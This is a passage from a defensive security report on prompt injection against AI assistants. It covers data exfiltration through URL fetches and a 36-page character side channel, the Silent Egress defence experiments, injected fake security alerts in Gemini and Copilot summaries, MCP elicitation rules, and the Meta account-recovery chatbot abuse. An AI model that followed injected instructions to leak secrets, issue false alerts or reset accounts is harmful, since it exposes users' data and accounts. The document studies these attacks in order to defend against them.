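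Software can partly fix this by stopping at each redirect and checking the new address before continuing. That doesn't help if the trusted server fetches the final address itself, as Bing did, because the second request doesn't pass through the assistant's software. It also doesn't help if an attacker has taken over part of a trusted site.

OpenAI also objects that people visit far more sites than any list can cover. A strict list would produce frequent warnings that users would learn to click through.

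### Addresses that are already public

OpenAI's alternative, published in January 2026, checks the exact address instead of the domain. An address that was public before the conversation, and independently of it, is unlikely to contain the user's private data. An address that the model has just composed from the contents of an email will almost never be public.

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that moves through public web pages and records the addresses it finds, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. This separation is essential because if the crawler also collected addresses from chats, an address containing a user's secret could enter the index and then pass the check.

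Before an agent loads an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in the index. If it finds one, the page or image loads. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link isn't verified and may share data from the conversation with another site. The warning displays the address and lets the user copy or open the link.

Unlike a list of trusted domains, this rule allows a little-known blog and blocks a newly composed address on a famous site. An open redirect on a trusted domain no longer helps an attacker much, because an address with fresh private data in its query won't match the index.

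The rule will also stop legitimate links that are unique to one person, such as a parcel-tracking page or a shared document. The user then has to decide from the warning whether the link is safe. A leak is easy to spot if the address contains a readable email title, but a model can encode the title to look like the random characters in an ordinary tracking link. The warning therefore protects users less than an automatic refusal would, and less still because some people click through warnings out of habit.

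OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) says the safeguard, now called Safe Url, is meant to detect when information the assistant learned in a conversation is about to go to a third party. The software then either shows the user what the assistant would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Matching addresses against a public index is an indirect way to detect such a transfer. Unlike searching the address for private data, it doesn't require the software to recognise the data, which may be encoded or split into pieces.

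OpenAI applies Safe Url to pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. As a separate protection, small applications inside ChatGPT run in an isolated environment that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. Embrace The Red describes uneven adoption as the final practical risk, since a developer who doesn't know about the safeguard may build a new feature without it. The missing check in the macOS and iOS apps suggests this worry is realistic.

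OpenAI says the check is designed only to protect against data leaking unnoticed through the URL, not against false or manipulative content on the page. An agent can therefore load a public page and still follow a malicious instruction on it.

### How much can still leak

An attacker can learn private data from which public addresses an agent requests, even if none of the addresses contains that data. Rehberger described this in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in the technical paper on its safeguard. The attacker needs 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit, and an instruction that tells the model which page stands for which character. The agent then visits the pages in the order that spells out a secret.

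The security company Radware used this method against ChatGPT in an attack called ZombieAgent. OpenAI had already restricted the agent from building new addresses, so the malicious email supplied a complete set of addresses, each ending in a different character. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI responded by stopping the agent from opening links from emails, except those that meet conditions such as appearing in a well-known public index. Rehberger thinks a larger website or blog probably already has 36 suitable pages in the index.

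If an agent fetches one of N permitted addresses and the attacker can see which, the choice reveals at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With 36 addresses, this is about 5.2 bits per fetch. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits. Three fetches can distinguish only 36³ = 46,656 values, while four can distinguish almost 1.7 million. The attacker therefore needs at least four fetches to get the code, or six if each fetch reveals one digit.

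The table gives the minimum number of fetches for this code and for a random 20-character key of letters and digits, which holds about 119 bits.

| Permitted addresses the attacker can observe | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a six-digit code | Fetches for a 20-character key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 120 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 6 |

These figures are best cases for the attacker, because they assume the model encodes the data without a mistake. They still show that the amount of data that can leak depends on the number of available addresses as well as the number of fetches. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could extend the vocabulary to thousands of addresses. With 1,000, a login code needs only two fetches.

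Limiting the number of fetches caps how much data can leak. With 36 addresses and a limit of three fetches, an attacker could narrow a login code to about 21 possibilities. If the service allows five wrong guesses, the attacker would then succeed almost a quarter of the time. A limit of one fetch would leave about 28,000 possibilities. Limits that protect short secrets are therefore too low for an agent that has to read dozens of web pages. Limits work much better against bulk theft. At one character per fetch, stealing a page of 3,000 characters would take 3,000 requests, which no ordinary task needs.

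A developer could apply a strict limit only to addresses that came from untrusted content, such as a stranger's email, and not to the agent's own searches. The count toward that limit should also continue across sessions, because a malicious email stays in the mailbox and the assistant may retrieve it again the next day. An access key may still work by then, although a login code will have expired.

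Rehberger proposes that the software either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it, or refuse to visit the same full address twice in a session. Either way, a repeated request never reaches the attacker. This seriously hinders the simplest version of the attack, because about 85% of six-digit codes repeat at least one digit. An attacker with more pages can get around it by using a different set for each position in the code.

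A stored copy protects completely if the software made it before the conversation began, because the attacker's server then receives no request. OpenAI uses this approach in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people at high risk of attack. The mode limits browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The user gives up current information and any page OpenAI has not stored. A malicious instruction in a cached page can still distort the answer, but the agent can't send data to the attacker by loading an address.

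The number of bits leaked is also a poor measure of harm. An attacker who wants to know whether a company has accepted a rival's offer needs only one bit. The agent can reveal it by which of two public images it loads, so even a limit of one fetch would not prevent the leak.

### Instructions and network controls compared

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared how well two defences work: telling a model not to leak data, and blocking the outgoing request in software. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent around Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and placed a secret in its input. When a user asked it to summarise a web page, the agent automatically read the page's title, description, text and links. One of these contained an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server.

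The researchers varied the position of the instruction (four options), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). It sent no such requests in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

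In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary that the user saw looked normal, so a safety check that reads only the final answer would have missed nearly all of them. Splitting the secret made it harder to detect in transit. Sensitive data was recognisable in the first request in 97% of runs when the agent sent the data whole and 26% when it sent pieces. But the split attacks failed more often, by 17 to 37 percentage points depending on where the instruction was placed, because the model had to carry out several steps correctly.

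For the comparison of defences, Lan and colleagues used the simplest attack, with the instruction in the page's text and the secret in a single request. They ran each condition 30 times:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% | 67% |
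| Markers around web content that label it as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and markers together | 57% | 57% |
| Allow-list of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The allow-list stopped every leak, even though the model tried to send the secret in every run. The standing instruction reduced the leaks by a third. Adding markers to the instruction lowered the leak rate from 67% to 57%, but with only 30 runs that difference could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the markers helped. More than half of the attacks got through with or without them.

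The other zeros in the table deserve less confidence. The filter for suspicious addresses, which Lan and colleagues call "redirect detection", blocked numeric addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect" or "steal". It did not follow redirects. The sample attack in their paper has "collect" in its address path, a word that a real attacker would simply change.

The experiment gives little evidence of how many leaks the word filter and the randomness filter would catch, because the agent tried to send data in only 23% and 0% of runs, respectively. These filters inspect an address after the model has written it, so the agent should have tried about as often as it did without any defence, unless the test also changed the model's input. Without such a change, the filter could not have made the model avoid writing random-looking values, as Lan and colleagues suggest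 it did.

The randomness filter also misses short secrets. It blocks a value if its Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied its characters are, exceeds 4 bits per character. A value of n characters can score at most log₂ n, so the filter can't block one with 16 characters or fewer. That includes every six-digit code and every four-character piece of a split secret. The filter would also pass the 20-character key that Lan and colleagues use as an example, which scores about 3.85.

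Lan and colleagues also did not test the allow-list against the attacks that have defeated such lists in practice. In their experiment, the agent sent the data directly to an attacker's domain that was not on the list. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a compromised trusted site or an open redirect, and they recommend checking the whole chain of redirects and comparing several requests to detect secrets split across them. Microsoft's experience with Bing is better evidence of how allow-lists perform against such attacks than the 100% in the experiment.

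The overall rate of 88% is not a good estimate for current products because the model was small, its standing instructions were minimal, and the secret was in plain view. Lan and colleagues did not test more capable models, but they argue that such models could be easier to exploit because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 succeeded in half of the tests. It was written like a routine email about a company reorganisation.

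## Requests for passwords, codes and keys

Controls on links and images protect private data that an assistant can already read. That data usually does not include a password until the user types one into the chat. An assistant that never asks for passwords, login codes or access keys has fewer secrets to leak, and its users have more reason to distrust a request for them.

### What happens to a secret in a chat

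Suppose an employee of the online shop asks the helpdesk assistant where a parcel is. The assistant has no access to the carrier's tracking service, so it asks for the shop's API key, a long string that identifies the shop to the carrier's software. Once the employee pastes the key into the chat, the host application sends it to the model, and usually sends it again with every later message because the model processes the whole conversation each time. The application may save the chat in its history, and the company that runs the model may log it. The model may also copy the key into a tool call, which sends it to whoever operates that tool. Deleting the message doesn't necessarily remove the other copies.

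From then on, an attacker can try to steal the key by injecting an instruction into any ticket or email. A leaked key is more serious than a leaked email title, which reveals one fact, because the attacker can use the carrier account until somebody cancels the key. Login codes expire within minutes, but an attacker who is signing in at that moment can still use them. An assistant with access to a mailbox may not need to ask the user for these codes, as Varonis showed with SearchLeak.

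When an assistant asks for secrets, users also get used to sharing them. Someone who has pasted keys into an assistant ten times without trouble will probably do it again when a stranger's email has prompted the assistant to ask. An operator can announce that its assistant will never ask for a password, but users can rely on this only if there are no legitimate exceptions.

The assistant can also help a thief steal credentials without asking for them, by sending the user to a fake sign-in page. This can happen without prompt injection, because models sometimes get web addresses wrong.

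### Wrong sign-in addresses

In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The questions were ordinary ones, such as a user might ask after losing a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 97 different domains. The right brand owned 64 of them, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. An attacker could have registered some of the unused domains and put fake login pages on them.

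Netcraft's numbers don't support its conclusion that over a third of people who ask a chatbot where to log in could end up on somebody else's site, because it counted each domain once, however often the model gave it. If a model gives a bank's real site nine times and an invented one once, half of the domains are wrong but only a tenth of the answers are. The study does show that plain questions can produce wrong addresses. Netcraft also found a live case in which the AI search engine Perplexity put an imitation page, hosted on Google's free website service, at the top of its answer to a request for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo.

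Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger measurement in 2026. It used 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to collect 2.1 million addresses from two small models released in 2025. About 37% of the addresses did not exist. Most of these were less dangerous than they sound, because the model had invented a page or a subdomain under a domain that somebody already owned, and an outsider can't normally register either. In 10.8% of the non-existent addresses, or about 4% of the whole collection, the domain itself was free for anyone to register. (Unit 42 also counts about 250,000 such domains, but its own breakdown leaves only about 87,630 addresses that could contain them.)

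Threat databases flagged 0.61% of the addresses as malicious. Phishing accounted for about a sixth of those, or roughly one address in a thousand. Unit 42 wrote its prompts to provoke mistakes, so ordinary users of the same models would probably see fewer mistakes. Lowering the randomness of the models' output from the highest setting to the lowest only reduced the share of non-existent addresses from 43% to 35%. Attackers can also predict an invented name if a model gives it consistently.

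Some attackers registered names that the models had invented. On 8 March 2026 both models produced addresses on an unregistered domain resembling a national postal service's marketplace. Somebody registered the domain on 31 March and put up a phishing site. This doesn't prove that the attacker got the name from a model, or that any victim reached the site through one. In another case, an attacker had registered a false domain for a bank 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. People and models may simply produce the same plausible names.

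Current assistants often search the web before answering, which should reduce invented addresses but brings in pages written by attackers. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025), a study of seven AI search products, found risky content or malicious addresses in many responses, even to harmless questions. In August 2026 Antipov reported that phishing pages can be tuned for AI search in a way that doubles their chances of appearing in ChatGPT's answers. ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) reports finding imitation login pages among the sites ChatGPT linked to during 30 days of monitoring. Dexter (2026), in *Пользователь потерял 2 миллиона долларов из-за фишинговой ссылки, которую дал ChatGPT*, reports that one user lost $2 million through such a link, although a single news item is weak evidence.

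The most recent rates concern shopping rather than sign-in pages. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about some 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned the user away. Smaller brands fared worse, as in Netcraft's study. Nobody seems to have measured how often current assistants give a false login page in reply to an ordinary question, and that rate can't be inferred from the shopping rates or Unit 42's.

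A simple fix for a company's own helpdesk assistant is to have the software insert sign-in addresses from a short list of genuine ones, so that the model only chooses which service the user needs. A general assistant can do this for the few hundred services its users ask about most, but not for every credit union.

### False security alerts in summaries

A false sign-in link is more persuasive when it comes with a reason to hurry. In July 2025 the researcher Marco Figueroa showed how an email could make Google's Gemini supply such a reason. According to TechBriefly (2025), the email contained instructions formatted to be invisible to the recipient. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini followed them and added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number for "support". The warning appeared in Google's own interface, where many people may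 trust it more than they would in a stranger's email.

Researchers at the security company Permiso later produced similar alerts in Microsoft Copilot. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where a user can ask Copilot to summarise an email. With Outlook's "Summarize" button, Copilot refused when the injected text was obvious, but behaved less predictably when the email was longer and more natural. In Outlook's chat pane, it was usually cautious. In Teams, it was the most likely to give a normal summary followed by the attacker's alert and link. Users had no way of knowing that Copilot's resistance to these attacks depended on where they used it.

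In some of Permiso's tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their contents into the link. A user who clicked would have leaked those messages even if they recognised the sign-in page as fake and typed nothing. Permiso reported the weakness on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out its fix on 11 March. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reports that in May Permiso described how hidden content in a web page could manipulate ChatGPT's page summaries in much the same way.

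Google said in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of anyone using Figueroa's method in real attacks. By October 2026, attackers were at least trying the general idea. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and an AI assistant.

Vendors have mostly responded by filtering what enters and leaves the model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that Google checks links in Gemini's responses against Safe Browsing, its service for detecting dangerous sites, and replaces any that look unsafe with the words "suspicious link removed". Google also tells users that Gemini in Gmail may leave a malicious message out of a summary or refuse to summarise at all. Microsoft intervenes earlier, with a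 filter added to its Defender email security product in July 2026. The filter quarantines messages when it is highly confident that they contain prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) turned it on by default only for customers with the more expensive plans.

Link redaction would not have stopped Figueroa's alert, because the alert contained a phone number and no link. Google had published its description of the redaction a month earlier. Redaction also works less well against new domains. Unit 42 points out that a newly registered domain has no history of abuse for a reputation service to find, and it saw such domains host malicious content within hours of registration. Stricter filtering can also mark harmless addresses as malicious, as a defence tested in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* did.

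Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google runs its link rules from a central policy engine, so staff can quickly block a new attack by editing a configuration instead of retraining a model.

A host application could also make false alerts look less official. It can show genuine security notices only in a part of the screen where the model cannot write, and display summaries as plain text without buttons or warning symbols. If a summary draws on mail from outside the company, the application can remove all links and phone numbers from the summary and let the user open the original message to find them. This would be slightly less convenient for users. An attacker could still write "call your bank", but the user would have to look up the number.

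### Form mode and URL mode in MCP

Sometimes a tool does need a credential. In MCP, a tool server can ask the user a question through the host application, a feature called elicitation. Servers also use it to collect harmless details or confirm a tool call. The June 2025 version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2025), prohibited servers from requesting sensitive information through elicitation, so a server that needed an API key had no standard way to get one. In November 2025 the protocol gained a second mode for such requests. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, sets out the current rules for both modes.

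In form mode, the server sends a short message and a list of fields, which the host application displays as a form. The fields can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list. The application must show which server is asking, let the user review and change the answers before sending them, and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. Everything the user enters passes through the host application, so servers must not use forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. They may ask for a name, an email address or a username, which do not give access to an account on their own.

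For secrets, servers must use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page outside the host application. For the shop's carrier account, it works like this:

1. The employee asks about a parcel, and the model writes a tool call to the carrier's tool server. The server has no key for this employee.
2. Instead of a result, the server returns a request for input, with a web address and a message explaining why it needs the key. The address must not contain personal data or credentials, and must not already be signed in to anything, since a malicious host application could then use it to impersonate the employee.
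3. The host application shows the name of the server, the full address and the domain, and asks for consent. Until the employee agrees, it may not open the address or fetch anything from it, even for a preview.
4. The application opens the page in a way that prevents both itself and the model from reading the page or what the employee types. On an iPhone, for example, it can use Apple's separate Safari view but not the kind of embedded browser that an app can inspect.
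5. The employee enters the key on the page, and the server stores it under the employee's identity.
6. The host application sends the original tool call again. The server checks whether it now has the key, and then either returns the parcel's location or asks once more.

The application receives confirmation only that the employee agreed to open the page, not that they completed it. In an earlier version, the server sent a notice of completion. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed this notice because repeating the tool call gives the same information.

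URL mode keeps the key away from the model and the host application, but the tool server still receives it. The employee has to trust whoever runs that server as much as they would trust any website they gave the key to.

The ban on secrets in forms also depends heavily on honest servers. A malicious server can give a text field any label, including "Password". The host application could refuse forms with suspicious labels. That would catch careless developers but miss a field called "your usual sign-in phrase". There may also be no person reading the form. According to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Python software kit, a host application that is itself an agent may generate an answer automatically. An agent with a key in its memory might therefore enter that key in the form.

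Both modes cover only elicitation requests sent by a server, not what the model writes in the chat. If a poisoned ticket leads the model to ask for the key in an ordinary sentence, no MCP rule applies. The host application needs its own check, such as the scan of replies described earlier or a filter on the input box that blocks messages containing common key formats.

### Phishing through URL mode

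URL mode requires users to accept that an assistant will sometimes send them to a sign-in page, and phishers rely on the same belief. A malicious server can send the address of an imitation page. MCP's main protection is that the host application displays the full address and asks the user before opening it. The application should also highlight the domain, since an attacker can put a bank's name at the front of an address that belongs to someone else. It should also warn about Punycode, an encoding for non-Latin letters that can make a false domain look almost identical to a real one. These measures help careful users, but someone who doesn't know which domain the carrier uses can't judge whether the address is genuine.

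Model Context Protocol also describes an attack that works through a legitimate server. Alice, the attacker, and Bob, the victim, use the same tool server. Alice starts a request to connect a third-party account, receives an address from the server, and persuades Bob to open it instead. Bob sees the service's genuine sign-in page, so checking the domain would not protect him. He approves the connection, thinking that it is for himself. The server treats the approval as Alice's and attaches Bob's account to her identity.

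To prevent this, the server must check that the person who opens the address is the one who made the request. One way is to send the user first to a page on the server's own website. That page reads the browser's session cookie, a small file that shows who is signed in, and checks whether that person made the request. If Bob opens Alice's address, their identities don't match and the server does not continue. The server must not simply accept the identity that the host application supplies, because an attacker can forge it.

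This check protects users of an honest server from one another. A dishonest server will not perform it, so host applications still have to decide which servers a user may connect to.

### When URL mode is unavailable

Some host applications can't open a page safely. MCP forbids servers to send a request in a mode the application doesn't support or to ask for secrets in a form. A server connected to such an application therefore can't use elicitation to ask for a secret, but a developer in a hurry may see the form as a reasonable substitute.

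The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a separate standard that connects agents to programs such as code editors, closes this gap explicitly. If the host application doesn't support URL mode, the agent must not fall back to a form and must either find another safe method or let the operation fail. ACP's elicitation feature closely follows MCP's and became stable on 24 July 2026, according to Agent Client Protocol (2026). ACP also names more secrets than MCP does, including private keys and account recovery codes, and forbids agents from putting credentials obtained through URL mode into the model's context.

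Failing closed in this way leaves some tasks unfinished. An employee with an old host application can't look up the parcel through the assistant and has to open the carrier's website. That is a minor inconvenience when the task is looking up a parcel, and developers who find it unacceptable have a reason to add URL mode.

In both MCP and ACP, a host application announces the modes it supports, but an empty announcement means "forms only" in MCP and "neither mode" in ACP. If an agent passed an empty ACP announcement on to an MCP server, the server could send forms that the application never offered to show. ACP requires agents to translate the announcement instead of copying it.

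### Delegated access with limited tokens

The user often doesn't need to give the tool server a password or key. With delegated authorization, usually through the OAuth standard, the user signs in to the service directly and approves a specific kind of access. The service then gives the tool server a token, a string that permits only that access. The shop's carrier could issue a token that reads tracking data for the shop's own parcels, expires after an hour and cannot book shipments. A stolen password would let an attacker do everything the shop can do until the password changed.

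MCP servers can start this process through URL mode. The server must never send the resulting token to the host application. It also must not log in to the carrier with the token that the host application uses to connect to the server, a practice called token passthrough. The user must authorise the server's access to the carrier separately.

Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. Services often issue a second, longer-lived token that renews the first, so an attacker who breaks into the tool server may keep access for weeks even if the first expires after an hour. Narrow permissions help only if developers request them. A token that gives "read-only" access to a whole mailbox also exposes the login codes sent there for other accounts. An attacker who injects instructions into the model's input doesn't need to steal the token, because the tool server will use it to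 carry out the model's tool calls.

### Credential stores

Many older services accept only a password or a fixed key. For these, a credential store can hold the secret and use it without showing it to the model, so the model can't repeat it. The model writes a tool call that refers to, for example, "the carrier account", and the store's software then adds the real key to the outgoing request.

The model can still direct the credential store to use a key in the wrong place. A false website may fool an agent just as it may fool a person. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports such a case. The store should therefore tie each secret to a fixed destination and send it nowhere else, just as a password manager does not fill in a password on an unfamiliar domain. The model must not be able to change that destination. The store also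 has to remove the secret from replies and error messages, since some services repeat the request, including the key, when an error occurs.

A secrets store keeps many secrets in one place, which makes a break-in there worse. It also doesn't change what each key permits. If a carrier's key can book shipments, a manipulated model can book them without seeing the key.

### Taking over the browser

When an agent operating a browser reaches a login page, the host application can pause it and give the user control. The user enters the password and any code, then returns control to the agent. To protect the password, the application has to stop sending screenshots, page text and keystrokes to the model while the user has control. Before the agent resumes, the application should check that the password field is empty or the page has changed.

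The user also has to know which site they are logging in to. The agent chose the page, perhaps by following a link in a stranger's message, and the user may take over only at the final step, when they see an ordinary-looking login form. The application should display the real domain outside the page area, where the page cannot imitate it. If the browser runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor's systems still handle the password, and the user's own password manager may not be available to detect a false domain.

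### Passkeys

Passkeys remove most of the risk of typing a secret into a false page, because the user has no secret to type. When the user sets one up, their device or password manager creates a pair of keys and gives the website only the public one. To sign the user in later, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key. The browser allows this only on the domain for which the user created the passkey. An imitation page on any other domain can't get a signature that the real site would accept, even if the user believes the page is genuine.

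One-time codes lack this protection. If a victim types a valid code into a fake page, the attacker can enter it on the real site before it expires. The kit behind the fake postal marketplace that Unit 42 found had a control panel that let its operator relay victims' codes by hand.

Passkeys protect less if the website still accepts passwords, because a phishing page can show a fake error and prompt for the password. They don't protect API keys, which software uses without a person present. They can also be awkward to use in a browser on someone else's computer, so an agent's vendor may direct users back to passwords when they take over the browser to log in.

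### Misuse of a signed-in session

Once a user has signed in, the website usually recognises the browser by its session cookie and doesn't ask for a password again. An agent that takes back control of that browser can do nearly everything the user can. If it then reads a malicious review on a shopping site, it may change the delivery address or place an order, and the site will treat the request as coming from a correctly authenticated customer, however safely the user signed in. An agent with access to a valid token or a stored key can misuse it in the same way. The Copilot leaks that Cato found also relied on the employee's own access and needed no stolen password.

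Developers can reduce what a session exposes by giving the agent a separate browser profile, signed in only to the site it needs, and by signing out when the task ends. If the service offers a separate account with fewer rights, that is even better, because the service then enforces the limits itself. For the shop, this could be a carrier login that lets the agent view parcels but not redirect them.

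Short sessions help less if the attacker can use one to obtain lasting access. An agent signed in for five minutes has time to add a recovery email address or create another API key, and either would still work after the session ends. A website can prevent this by requiring the password or passkey again before such changes, as long as the agent cannot supply it.

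## Account recovery, payments and other sensitive workflows

Adding a recovery email address takes one step, but whoever controls that address can then reset the password and lock the owner out. This is a sensitive workflow, a sequence of steps that changes who has access to something, who gets paid or what an organisation discloses. Other examples are changing a supplier's bank details and sending a customer's records to someone who claims to be the customer. The individual steps often look routine, so a gate that checks each tool call separately may miss their combined effect.

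### Harm from the first step

Starting a sensitive workflow can do damage even if nobody completes it. When someone requests a password reset, the service usually emails a code or a link to the account's owner. If an attacker can already influence an assistant that reads the owner's mail, the request creates a new code or link that the assistant could leak.

Someone worn down by a dozen reset messages in a day may also overlook the one that reports a real change, or approve a request just to stop the messages. If a service locks an account as soon as anyone reports it stolen, a stranger can shut the owner out with a false report. An assistant can cause these problems by accident, for instance by treating "I can't find the login page" as a request for a new password.

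Developers need a gate both before the first message goes out and before the final change. Any limit on attempts has to apply per account, because an attacker can open as many chat sessions as they like.

### How attackers used Meta's assistant to take over accounts

Meta acknowledged in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its support had not always met expectations, and said it was testing an AI support assistant. The assistant launched in March 2026. According to Meta (2026), it could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, would later be able to take such actions on Instagram, and typically responded in under five seconds. Meta had also started using it in selected cases in the United States and Canada to help people who could not log in to either service.

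Attackers exploited Instagram's login help assistant to take over accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, released on Telegram, in which the attacker named somebody else's account and asked the assistant to link a new email address to it. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker reset the password. The attacker had also disguised their location to appear near the owner's home. The hackers said they had taken short usernames with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars.

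The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at the attacker's own address. Nothing in the process established that the address belonged to the account's owner. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, confirms that this check was missing. When someone gave an address with no previous connection to the account, the system sent a reset link there instead of rejecting the request.

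Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone, were much safer. Meta writes that an attacker who had reset the password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication, and the hackers said their method failed on accounts that had it. Meta's letter and the hackers' statement contradict an early report by Tangermann (2026), *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, that the new email address let attackers complete two-factor authentication.

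Two-factor authentication worked because the faulty recovery process did not replace the second factor. It would have failed if the assistant could also have registered a new phone for whoever was in the chat. Meta's *Customer support* page lists two-factor authentication setup among the assistant's functions, so developers need to protect it at least as carefully as the password reset.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225, including 30 in Maine. They date the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Telegram messages reviewed by the news site 404 Media suggested the weakness had existed for several months, according to Tangermann.

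this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported the total as "at least" 20,225, but "at most" is probably closer. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counted 37 users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had likely entered. It called this an upper bound because some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts. If Meta counted the national total in the same way, the total also leaves out people whose passwords attackers changed but whose second factor kept the attackers out.

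Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, removed the faulty code and cancelled all outstanding reset links created through the tool. It then made everyone who might have been affected authenticate again before using their account. Before relaunching the tool, Meta promised to check email addresses against existing account information, and it began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

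A spokesperson announced on Monday 1 June that the problem was fixed. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* relays TechCrunch's report that more users lost access on Tuesday and that people in the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. This doesn't show that the fix failed, because some of those users may have lost their accounts over the weekend and noticed only on Tuesday, and people selling stolen accounts are unreliable sources. Meta confirms that someone hacked the best-known victim, the dormant Instagram account of the Obama White House, but disputes that the hacker used this method.

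### Was the chatbot at fault?

In its letter, Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. Critics instead blame Meta's decision to give a chatbot this much authority. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift says that Meta gave the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, goes further and argues that Meta can block this tactic but not the many others like it, because chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

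The attacker made a request that a genuine account owner who had lost their old mailbox might make in almost the same words, so a detector for malicious text would have had little to find. The attacker did not need to hide an instruction or override the operator's. Willison (2026) is right that the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection, though the experts Reuters consulted classify it that way.

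This partly supports Meta. A plain web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent the same reset links, and a correct check would have blocked them no matter how easily the model could be tricked. Schneier's objection is decisive if the model determines who owns an account, but much weaker if other software does that and the model only passes on the request.

But Meta's explanation does not answer Westnedge's point, because a missing ownership check is a missing access control. A tool that can start a password reset for any account has dangerous authority, and whoever connected it had to make sure the check ran on every route to the reset. The distinction between a sound tool and a faulty code path made no difference to the victims. Meta has not explained how the faulty path came about, so it is unclear whether the assistant's launch created it or exposed an older mistake.

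Criminals have long talked support staff into handing over accounts, as a researcher quoted by Krebs on Security points out. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* assumes that a human agent would have verified the caller, but only some would. A back-end check that nobody in the conversation can waive protects accounts even when an employee or a model has been persuaded to hand them over.

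### Controls for account recovery

The simplest protection is to leave the email address out of the tool call. The model specifies the account, and the service sends the reset link to the address on file, so the model cannot supply a wrong address. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed this and added that the model should never have access to the reset link or code.

The reset service also must not rely on the model to report the result of the identity check. If the reset tool accepts an "identity verified" field that the model fills in after talking to the customer, an attacker only has to convince the model. The service should instead look up the result in a record that the model cannot write to, and refuse the reset if there is no result.

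Meta's bug affected one route into the recovery process, which is a reason to put the check inside the service that changes the password. If each website, app and assistant performs its own check instead, an attacker can use any route where the check was forgotten. Testers can look for this fault by requesting a reset to an unknown address through every route and confirming that each request fails.

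Contact details on file are useful for account recovery only if the account owner added them. A service can require step-up authentication to add an address, then wait, say, 30 days before using that address for recovery.

Owners who have lost access to their old mailbox need another way to prove who they are. A passkey is the strongest common option if they still have the device. Meta also recognises devices and places that an owner has used before, and accepts an optional selfie video. A familiar location is weak evidence because the attackers could imitate it. A selfie video does not help with a company's account that has never shown its owner's face.

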